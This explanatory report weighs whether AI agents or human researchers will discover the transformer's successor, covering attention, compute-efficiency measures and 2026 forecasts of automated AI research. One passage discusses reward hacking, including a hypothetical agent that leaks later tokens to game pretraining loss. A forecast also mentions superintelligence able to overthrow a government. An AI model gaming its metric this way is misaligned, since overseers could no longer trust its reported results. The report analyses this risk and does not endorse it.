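# Will AI systems or human researchers discover the next architecture advance as large as the transformer?

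## What the transformer changed, and what would count as an equal advance

The transformer is a design for neural networks, the trainable programs behind modern AI. Eight researchers working at Google published it in June 2017, and almost all leading AI models still use it, with many refinements. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call it "the standard architecture for building large language models". Meanwhile, AI systems have begun to do AI research. A language model can now propose an idea, write the code, run the experiment and use the result to choose what to try next. People in the field disagree about whether such systems or humans will find the next advance as large as the transformer, and some doubt that any single design will matter so much again. Judging whether an advance is that large requires knowing what the transformer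 changed.

### Architecture, training and loss

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and large models have billions of them. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A network's architecture is the fixed plan of which operations it performs, in what order, and how information passes between them.

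Training sets the weights, which start out random, and doesn't change the plan. The network predicts the next token of some real text. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction (these directions together are the gradient), and shifts every weight a little that way. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. This first stage is called pretraining. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to use what it has learned.

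Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a token loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0, so lower is better. Pretraining loss is also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss.

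Small changes in loss can matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures OpenAI published for its own models, tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times as fast after that. A fall of 0.022 means the probability the model typically gives to the right token has risen by about 2%.

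Models can become more useful in ways that loss does not measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, regards loss as key to understanding progress in AI and wants developers to adopt it as a common yardstick. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and found that, among those with equal loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as the best scores in the whole group. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the closed laboratories. Even so, a more capable model does not necessarily have a better architecture.

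The other quantity is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, reports training its smaller model for 12 hours on eight chips, each running at an estimated 9.5 trillion operations a second. That is 43,200 seconds × 8 × 9.5 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

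We can measure an idea by how much it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. A change that halves this compute has a compute-efficiency gain of 2. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) defines the same measure under the name "compute-equivalent gain". Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define it more exactly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute $C$ and the new method reaches the same level with $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$, which can change with the amount of compute.

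### How an LSTM reads a sentence

Before 2017, the usual design for language was the recurrent network, especially the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, introduced in 1997. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each step to the next. This memory consists of a cell state $c$, which is the long-term store, and a hidden state $h$, which the rest of the network receives.

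At step $t$ the LSTM takes the vector for the new token together with the hidden state from the step before. From these it computes some candidate content, $g$, and three "gates", which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f$ multiplies the old cell state, so that a 1 keeps an entry and a 0 wipes it. The input gate $i$ sets how much of the candidate content goes in. Last, the output gate $o$ sets how much of the updated cell shows up in the new hidden state:

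$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The LSTM then moves to the next token.

The gates were added to fix two problems with the plain recurrent network. Rudzicz writes in *M49*, a university course page, that "a single vector does too much", since it has to store the past and serve the current step at once. The second problem was in training. The gradient had to travel backwards through every step and was multiplied at each one, so over a long text it tended to shrink to nothing. The plus sign in the LSTM's first equation gives the gradient an additive route, along which it fades more slowly.

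The LSTM still loses old content, only more slowly. If a forget gate keeps 99% of an entry at each step, about 0.004% of it remains after 1,000 steps. The LSTM can hold the gate closer to 1, but then old content takes up space that new content needs, and the state stays at 512 numbers whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

The slowness has a simpler cause. Each step needs the hidden state from the step before it, so the network must process the steps in order. GPUs, the chips on which researchers train networks, are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, and working through one step at a time leaves most of that capacity idle. Engineers can use some of it by running several texts side by side, but as Vaswani and colleagues pointed out, memory limits how many, especially when the texts are long.

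### Attention, and the block around it

Attention lets each position in a sequence draw information directly from the others, weighted by relevance. Researchers were already adding it to recurrent networks before 2017. Vaswani and colleagues kept the attention and removed the recurrence. Their formula is short:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

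For each token, the network uses weights learned in training to compute three vectors: a query, a key and a value. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of these vectors, with one row per token. The product $QK^{\top}$ (the raised T means that the rows of $K$ become columns) gives each pair of tokens a score by multiplying one token's query and the other's key entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is high when the query and the key point the same way. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by $V$ then combines the values in those proportions, and the token receives the result from the rest of the text. Vaswani and colleagues found parts of the trained model that apparently linked the word "its" to whatever it referred to.

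The letter $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key, which was 64 in the original model. If the entries behave like independent random numbers with variance 1, a score without scaling has variance $d$, so its typical size is √64, or 8. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a gap of 8 between two of them makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. One token would get nearly all the weight, and the gradient would almost vanish. Dividing the scores by the square root of $d$ brings their typical size back to about 1.

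Several additions make the formula usable. The network runs eight attention operations ("heads") in parallel, each on a narrower slice, which takes about as much computation as one at full width. A single head did noticeably worse at translation. The formula ignores word order, so the network adds to each token's vector a pattern of numbers that depends on the token's position. A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token, so a mask sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, and softmax gives them a weight of zero. The mask lets every position in a text serve as a training example in the same pass. Writing doesn't get the same speedup, because a finished transformer still produces its output one token at a time.

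A transformer block is attention followed by a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. In the original transformer, this layer expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and shrinks the result back to 512. Each of these two parts has a residual connection, an idea from image recognition. The network adds the part's input to its output, so that $x$ becomes $x + \text{Sublayer}(x)$, and then rescales the sum. The addition leaves a direct path from the bottom of the stack to the top. Without it, signals in a deep stack would fade or blow up as each layer multiplied them, much as they do in a long recurrent chain. The 2017 model had one stack of six blocks to process the source sentence and another six to generate the translation. Language models now commonly use a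 single, much taller stack.

### One thousand tokens

The table below compares one layer of each kind for a text of 1,000 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers. The arithmetic rows use the growth rates from the 2017 paper and leave out constant factors.

| | LSTM layer | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must run in order | 1,000 | a small fixed number |
| Comparisons between tokens | none | 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 |
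| Steps between the first token and the last | 999 | 1 |
| Arithmetic at 1,000 tokens | about 260 million | about 510 million |
| Arithmetic at 10,000 tokens | about 2.6 billion | about 51 billion |

The million comparisons do not depend on one another, so a GPU can carry them out together as one large matrix multiplication. At this length the attention layer does at least as much arithmetic as the LSTM, but it finishes sooner because almost none of its work depends on earlier steps. The third row relates to forgetting, because information from the first token reaches the last directly instead of passing through 999 rounds of gating.

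The bottom row shows the transformer's main drawback, which is that comparisons grow with the square of the text's length. A text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons, whereas an LSTM would need ten times as many steps. This was not a problem for the short sentences in translation work, but it is a serious one for book-length inputs. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested letting each position attend only to its neighbours, which would reduce the number of comparisons but lengthen the paths between distant tokens. Many later designs intended to improve on the transformer also try to avoid this quadratic growth.

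The trade-off worked very well for the tasks of 2017. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation, measured by BLEU, which rates overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks, scored 26.4 and used about 23 times as much compute.

Later estimates of the transformer's gain disagree. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares 103 published transformers with 127 other models and estimates a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers under matched conditions and estimated a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, with the gap widening as compute grows. The first figure is an average over models that differed in many other ways. The second comes from a cleaner comparison but is extrapolated from networks of under 30 million weights. Together,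 the two studies support only a rough range, from several-fold to a hundredfold.

### Three tests of size

An advance as large as the transformer has to work across many tasks, and it has to either remove a limit on scaling or bring gains that grow with scale. The leading models also have to use it.

The second requirement excludes the most candidates. Gundlach and colleagues also measured the refinements that researchers have made to training and to the transformer itself, such as better ways to encode position and to rescale signals between layers. Several of these are now standard everywhere, so they meet the requirements for breadth and adoption. But most were worth less than a factor of 2 each, and together they made almost no difference to how performance improved with compute. A hundred more like them could add up to a lot, but none is as large an advance as the transformer. A design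 that outperformed all others at weather forecasting but didn't help with language would fail the breadth requirement.

Adoption is the most debatable of the three tests. It depends partly on fashion and on chips and software that companies have already tuned for transformers, so a better design could lose for those reasons. It is also hard to observe, because the leading laboratories disclose little about what is inside their models. Raschka welcomed even OpenAI's chart of its loss as rare openness. A successor could be in use today without outsiders knowing. The test still belongs here because a design that nobody builds on does not do what the transformer did.

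It also delays the verdict. In June 2017 the transformer had plainly removed a limit on scaling, but the only evidence that it worked broadly came from two translation tasks and one English parsing task, where it came close to the best specialised system. Nobody had adopted it yet, so these tests would have been inconclusive that summer.

### Who found it?

Finding a new architecture involves at least four jobs: choosing the problem, proposing the design, testing it, and recognising its value early and confidently enough to spend serious money on it. Testing includes writing the code, running the experiments and tuning the result. Different people often do these jobs. The eight transformer researchers said in a footnote which of them had proposed replacing recurrence, which had built the first models and which had tried many variants.

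Suppose engineers at a laboratory are tired of how much compute attention uses, which grows with the square of the input length. They write a brief for a research agent, a language model that runs its own experiments, and give it a small test model and a target loss. Over a month the agent devises, trains and ranks 4,000 layer designs. Number 212 is odd and has a mediocre score. A researcher skimming the results sees that its disadvantage shrinks each time the model gets bigger, suspects that it will overtake the rest, and persuades the laboratory to pay for a large training run. It does overtake them, and within two years every leading model uses the layer.

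The headline "AI found it" would be only partly true. The agent proposed the winning design, which no person had thought of, and did nearly all the testing. But it did not choose the problem, and it failed to recognize the design's value, ranking it 212th. The headline would have been fair if the agent had spotted the trend itself and asked for the large run.

From here on, this report counts AI systems as the main source of an advance if they propose the design and also either choose the problem or recognise the design's worth. Humans are the main source if they propose the design, or if they both choose the problem and pick the design out of what a machine has produced. No amount of testing makes either one the main source. Where people and systems share a job, the credit for it goes to whichever did more. The rule requires AI systems to do more than propose the design because a list of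 4,000 designs, with the right one at number 212, is not a discovery until someone recognises the right one. By this rule the invented layer is narrowly a human advance, though some readers will think that gives the agent too little credit.

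## The case that AI systems will find it

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is betting that there is another new architecture to find, as big a gain "as transformers were over LSTMs", and he says models are finally smart enough to help with that kind of work. He was speaking on 14 February 2026 at TreeHacks, Stanford University's student hackathon, where someone had asked which part of AI was now undervalued but could suddenly take off, as OpenAI was in 2016. Dubach quotes the remark in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*.

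Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that making models bigger will not by itself produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across intellectual work. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he treated Altman's remark as a retreat, since Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. That reading doesn't fit the rest of the talk. Altman told the same audience that students then in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI, which means about 2028, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). He did not make that forecast depend on a new architecture. He has also argued that the data clearly support continued scaling, as The Decoder reported in *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers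 held AI back*. Marcus and Altman agree that there is a better architecture to look for but disagree about whether AGI depends on finding it.

Altman's claim about who will find it is modest, because a model that only writes the test code would count as helping. In the remarks The Decoder reported, he also conceded that language models "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that call for good judgment. Recognising one promising design among thousands of mediocre ones may well be such a task.

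### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, made a much bolder case in November 2026. Earlier in the year Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the forecast is that AI systems will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Laid out as premises, the argument goes like this:

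1. AI systems now solve well-scoped open problems in mathematics, including famous ones.
2. AI research rewards measured results more than theory. A laboratory will use a method that trains better models even if nobody can explain why it works.
3. The goals of AI research have verifiable proxies, which are measurements that a machine can check and that stand in for the real goal. The main one is pretraining loss, also called held-out loss.
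4. So AI research will go the way that mathematics has gone.

The argument covers AI research in general, and a new architecture is only one possible result. Current systems are good at working on a problem for a long time and at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel thinks that sort of work could have produced the transformer, and that people could have invented it two years earlier. If that is right, the same sort of work might also produce the transformer's successor.

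### Ten thousand agents

Patel says that a language model could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was still describing fairly small successes. In *Import AI 455*, he cites a team that tried one of Google's Gemini models on about 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The team got 13 solutions and considered one of them mildly interesting.

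Four months later OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, by developing a singularity (a point where some quantity becomes infinite) in finite time. The proof has a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). An internal OpenAI system produced the proof, and the company also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

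The system consisted of about 10,000 AI agents, which worked for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on such systems, Patel calculates that one person thinking full time would need about 4,000 years to get through as much. Each agent generated an average of 13 million tokens, at 41 tokens a second, which would take that person about five months. Brown explained that a model does better the longer it thinks, but nobody wants to wait three years for a reply, so OpenAI runs many agents at once. Splitting the work is less efficient because no single agent sees everything, and Brown admitted that there is little good science yet on how well it works at this scale.

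The origin of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on a related proof, says that work done in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, influenced the direction OpenAI took (Ferreira, 2026, *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*). OpenAI denies any ties to other research (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). According to Live Science, Buckmaster had unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it. OpenAI says it never saw the work and that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, for a fluid with no outside force, which also relied heavily on AI. Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes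 singularity...* (November 2026).

Patel's first premise holds whether Buckmaster or OpenAI is right, because the proof checks out and no group of people could have done that much work in 88 hours. The two disagree about where the method came from, which matters a lot for predicting who will find the next architecture. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a plan that people had already found, which is closer to testing an idea than to proposing one. If OpenAI is right, the agents both proposed the idea and tested it.

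Either way, people had chosen the problem long before and offered a prize for solving it, so the agents did not have to work out that a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations would be worth finding. Nobody has given a comparably precise statement of the problem that the transformer's successor will solve.

### Proofs and questions

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a version of this worry about mathematics. In a passage Patel quotes, Ord grants that AI systems are starting to automate proof but sees "very little evidence" that they can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields.

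Patel first replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do those things. That only shows how much a system can do with a question someone else has asked. The rest of the reply is better. Mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing group theory did far more for the subject than settling an obscure conjecture about dots on a plane would. AI laboratories care more about results, such as cheaper training and smarter models, than about understanding, and in Patel's view the last 15 years of progress needed little new theory. Working through thousands of conjectures would be a poor way to do mathematics, but the equivalent in AI research would be enormously valuable.

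This seems right for most AI research. Persistent, incremental work would be expected to produce the small refinements that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and a system that kept finding more of them would be useful. It is less clear for an advance as large as the transformer. The task in 2017 was well scoped: translate better and train faster. But the decisive step was to question whether a language network needed recurrence at all, while other researchers were improving recurrent networks. An agent told to make the LSTM faster might have spent its whole budget doing that, while one told to reduce the number of steps that must run in order, by any means, might well have arrived at the transformer. The result would have depended on how the instructions were worded, which is Ord's point on a small scale.

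Even if Ord is right and AI systems stay poor at choosing problems, they could still be the main source of the next architecture by proposing the design and recognising its value. Whether they can do this depends on the third premise.

Results in AI research are also harder to verify than mathematical proofs. Lean can confirm a proof conclusively, but a new layer that works in a small network may not work in a larger one. Testing that means training the larger network, which takes money and time however many agents are available. Ten thousand agents can work in parallel for 88 hours, but they can't make one large training run finish ten thousand times sooner, so Patel's analogy holds best where experiments are quick and inexpensive.

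### Can a machine tell that a design is good?

The argument depends most on the third premise. If a machine can measure whether an architecture is better, agents can try designs, keep the good ones, and recognize a great one. Otherwise, agents will produce long lists of designs, and people will search them for the one that matters.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses an objection to this premise that Cindy Wu raised on X. Wu argued that improving a score is the easy part, and that someone first has to define it. If they define it carelessly, a system may find a way to raise its score without doing what the designers wanted, which is called reward hacking. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measurements that a system can't cheat, including creating the data and test environments this requires, and that Patel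 had assumed this work was already done.

Patel answers that pretraining already has this measurement in held-out loss, since lowering it is the goal of pretraining and not just a proxy for progress. Patel also offers several measurements that do not depend on a model's internal workings: how fast it masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and whether a model that knows nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

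Patel has the stronger argument about architectures, more so than about AI research as a whole, because architectures can be tested more cleanly than most questions in AI. A researcher can train two designs on the same text with the same amount of compute and see which ends with the lower loss. Since both designs use the same data, the part of Wu's objection that concerns data mostly doesn't apply.

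Even this test can be fooled. A transformer's mask stops it from using later tokens when it predicts the next one. Suppose an agent invents a complicated layer that lets a little information from later tokens leak back. The model can now copy part of the answer, so its loss falls sharply and the design goes to the top of the ranking, although it is useless for writing text. This leak is easy to detect by changing a late token and seeing whether any earlier prediction changes. But somebody has to think of that check, and then of checks for other leaks, and an agent that runs thousands of experiments will stumble on any leak that remains. Wu's objection therefore applies here after all, though the problem it describes is more a nuisance than a barrier.

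A more serious gap is that loss doesn't measure some of what makes a model useful, as Ivanov's study of open models showed. Suppose the next great architecture lets a model keep learning from its work for months. Its loss on ordinary text might be no better than a transformer's, so a search that ranked designs by loss would discard it. Patel's video-game test could identify such a design, but a small experimental model would probably fail that test whatever its architecture. The general relativity test is worse, since every model anyone could afford to train in bulk would score zero. These tests can confirm that a finished system is impressive, but they give an agent little help in choosing among 4,000 small ones.

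Patel also replies that real advances show up everywhere. Researchers built the transformer to beat the best systems at translation, and it turned out to predict Wikipedia text and generate images as well. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began with school mathematics and simple coding but proved useful far more widely. On this view, it hardly matters which measurement the agents use, because a general improvement will improve the results on all of them.

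A design that scores well on one test isn't necessarily a great architecture, even if every great architecture scores well on many tests. This is a problem for an agent, which has to infer a design's quality from its scores. Many ideas must have looked good on translation in 2017 and then had no lasting influence. Agents can address this by scoring each candidate on many different tasks, though that makes the search slower and more expensive.

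So the third premise is mostly true of architectures that lower loss in models small enough to train by the thousand. The transformer may have been one of these, and if its successor is another, Patel's case is strong. The case is much weaker if the successor's benefits appear only in large models, or in abilities that nobody has thought to measure.

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the training data and architectures used from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better ways to generate artificial text. This work needs no experts other than machine-learning researchers, so AI systems that can do machine-learning research could take it over. That supports the wider argument more than the prediction about architecture. Agents guided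 by measured gains may find that improving the data brings the quickest progress, and leave the transformer unchanged.

### Clark's case for automation without genius

Clark reaches a similar forecast without assuming that AI systems are creative. Clark estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no people involved. In Clark's view, most AI research consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it, and making it bigger again. Clark cites Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and offers evidence that machines can now do the laborious part.

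Much of this evidence comes from tests of skills that AI researchers use every day. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce a published paper's results from its code, it rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in fifteen months. Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up a small program that trains a language model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

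One of Clark's tests, PostTrainBench, is closer to research than the others. An agent has to improve a small pretrained model by training it further, and the result is compared with the version that the model's developers released. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the human teams. That was already a respectable result for a task that requires a good deal of judgment from experienced people, and the pace of change on the other tests suggests that the gap has since closed.

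All these tests concern testing ideas rather than coming up with them, and Clark thinks that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas". The essay's examples, both invented by people, are the transformer and the mixture-of-experts model, which saves compute by using only some of its parts for each token. Clark also mentions Move 37, the strange and brilliant move that the program AlphaGo played against a Go champion in 2016. Writing in May, he took it as a mildly bad sign that no greater machine insight had replaced it in ten years. The Navier–Stokes proof may now be such an insight, though this again depends on where the method came from.

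Patel and Clark are on the same side of this question but disagree about what kind of advance the transformer was. Patel regards it as a recombination of known parts, which AI systems are good at, while Clark regards it as one of the rare leaps they have not made. If Clark is right, full automation could arrive on schedule and still produce no new architecture, because the successor that a system trains could be another transformer.

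Clark's version has one advantage over Patel's. Once AI systems do nearly all the research, they will probably make the next large discovery because few people will still be looking for it. Their ideas would not need to be more inventive than people's on average, as long as they had many more of them and could tell which were good. Human researchers would have to make the discovery before then, so the outcome depends largely on how soon AI systems take over the research.

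### How soon

In November 2026, people who expect AI to take over AI research shortened their timelines after outside evaluators reported a marked speed-up inside Anthropic. Patel put the question to Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Later that month, Patel hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the new forecasts and added another in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

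| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | Event | Timing or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | February | AGI | by about 2028 |
| Clark | May | AI builds its own successor with no people involved | 30% by the end of 2027, over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | November | AI matches the best human AI researchers | a couple of years, possibly months |
| Christiano | November | superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
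| Mowshowitz | November | AI that can fully automate AI research | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | November | an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |

These people are forecasting different things, so the rows don't show a consensus. Christiano's figure assumes that nobody slows development down. Mowshowitz warns that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a real possibility. Erdil, in the debate with Kokotajlo, gave the intelligence explosion about a 20% chance before 2029 and put the median date for full automation at 2040. Several forecasters also have a stake in the matter, since Altman runs OpenAI, Christiano sits on its board, and Clark co-founded Anthropic.

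None of the forecasts in the table is about a new architecture, but if the shorter timelines are right, human researchers may have only two or three years to find one before AI systems are doing most of the searching. Clark has said that a failure by AI systems to build their own successors by the end of 2028 would count against the forecast. Clark would then conclude that the current technology has some fundamental deficiency that will take human invention to overcome.

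## The case that humans will remain the main source

Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts most of what Clark says about engineering but doubts that it will lead to a new kind of model. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) suggests that top researchers in industry expect AI to outdo them at their own jobs within a few years because they are watching coding agents take over the engineering. He agrees that models will soon be superhuman at programming large GPU clusters and that experiments will become far easier to run, but he doesn't think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature".

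Engineering suits agents because its results are easy to measure, for example in tokens per second on a GPU or the cost of an answer. Companies have already cut the cost of serving a model by 10% to 30% after announcing its price. Lambert expects agents to continue making such improvements until models run close to the chips' limits. Most of the easy gains should take only a few years, and after that there will be little room to improve GPU performance further.

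In an earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert argued that agents lack the kind of thinking that led someone to try training GPT-3, or to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to get o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Agents can make a model a bit better by trial and error against a narrow signal such as loss, but researchers look through the data, develop intuitions and then bet a lot of compute on a hunch. Lambert's own team, working on a model called Tülu 3, found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics, which he calls a lucky find. The essay also discussed why AI had made no discoveries, but that part is out of date because he wrote it before the Navier–Stokes proof.

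Lambert concedes in his October essay that it is reasonable to expect agents to take over pretraining research within two or three years, by about 2029, at least for architecture and data selection "to serve our current class of models". His case therefore depends on the next big architecture falling outside that class.

The transformer came partly out of an engineering complaint about slow training, and an AI agent given a similar complaint might also produce something different in kind. Lambert argues that good ideas will be worth more once engineering is cheap. That is probably true, but those ideas could come from either humans or AI systems.

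### Six days and two rejected papers

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan have tried to measure the difference between engineering and research. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take self-improving AI seriously. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Most tests of AI research ability, including the ones Clark relies on, use tasks with easily checked answers.

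Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which all three of them worked on. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down their main research questions, then gave these questions to leading AI agents, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. Those same researchers then reviewed what the agents had written. This avoids two common problems, because the agents could not have seen the answers in training and the reviewers knew the questions very well.

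The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the reviewers rejected both papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains what went wrong, after the team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own AI-written reviews contained many of the criticisms that the experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

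These agents could test ideas and propose at least some good ones, but they were bad at recognising which ideas deserved more work, as in the example of the layer ranked 212th. Clark describes a slightly different weakness, an inability to invent radical new ideas. The researchers who ran the agents disagree about which weakness they saw. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they fixed on an early view and could not make use of criticism.

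Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan are well known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress. They acknowledge that this could have influenced the work, and they recruited collaborators who don't all share their view. Some of the failures also look easy to fix. An agent that leaves half its budget unspent probably needs better instructions or a little more training, but one that drops a good idea because of a bad experiment has a deeper problem.

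Even if agents are much worse at open-ended research than at tasks with verifiable results, it isn't clear which kind of work finding a new architecture is. AI as Normal Technology grants that improvements to the speed and efficiency of existing systems can be verified, and that agents have made rapid progress on them. An architecture that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute is an efficiency gain, so agents might find it without being any good at open-ended research.

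The essay also appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If a fraction $p$ of the work goes $s$ times faster, the whole job goes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If agents do half of the work of research a hundred times faster, Amdahl's law implies that research as a whole goes only about twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half at the old speed. If agents do 90% of the work, it goes about nine times as fast. The law is about speed rather than credit, but it suggests how humans could remain the main source of the discovery while doing very little of the work, if the slow part they keep is choosing problems and recognising good designs.

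### A hundred years to see the point

Better training might give agents this judgment. Patel, whose argument from mathematics is the boldest case for AI systems, also makes one of the better arguments that such training will be hard. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that arrives soon after the work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel suggests that the reward for some of the best ideas takes a century to arrive, as with group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

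Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations of degree two, three and four, and for a long time they looked for one for degree five. Lagrange noticed that it helps to look at how an expression changes when you swap its letters. There are 24 ways to arrange the letters in $(a+b)(c+d)$, but they give only three different values, which lets you reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. To do the same for degree five, Lagrange needed an expression in five letters that takes only three or four values. No such expression exists, so although he had found the right way to think about the problem, he didn't solve it.

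About fifty years later, Abel proved that no general formula exists for equations of degree five. Galois then saw that the symmetries behind the formulas deserved a theory of their own. He tried five times to publish his ideas, but experts rejected them, with some reason, because his papers were incoherent in places. About twenty years passed after his death in a duel before Liouville recognized something valuable in his notes, and another twenty or so before Jordan developed them into something like modern group theory. Physicists began using the theory to study particles in the twentieth century. An agent rewarded for solving open problems would have received no reward for Galois's work, since Abel had already settled the famous problem of degree five.

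The mathematician Terence Tao gives an even stronger example in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Terence Tao*. When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system, his theory predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been patching for over a thousand years. It became more accurate only after Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses. A search that kept whichever theory had the lower error would have rejected Copernicus's. Tao adds that progress often comes from dropping an assumption, such as the idea that species never change. The transformer's designers did something similar when they dropped recurrence.

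Tao thinks AI has made ideas very easy to generate, so the hard part is now deciding which are good. He says judging an idea's promise "may never be something that you can just reinforcement learn", because whether an idea turns out to be fruitful depends on what other people later do with it. One of his examples is the transformer. He says some other architecture could have been the first to handle language well, and everyone would then have standardised on that one.

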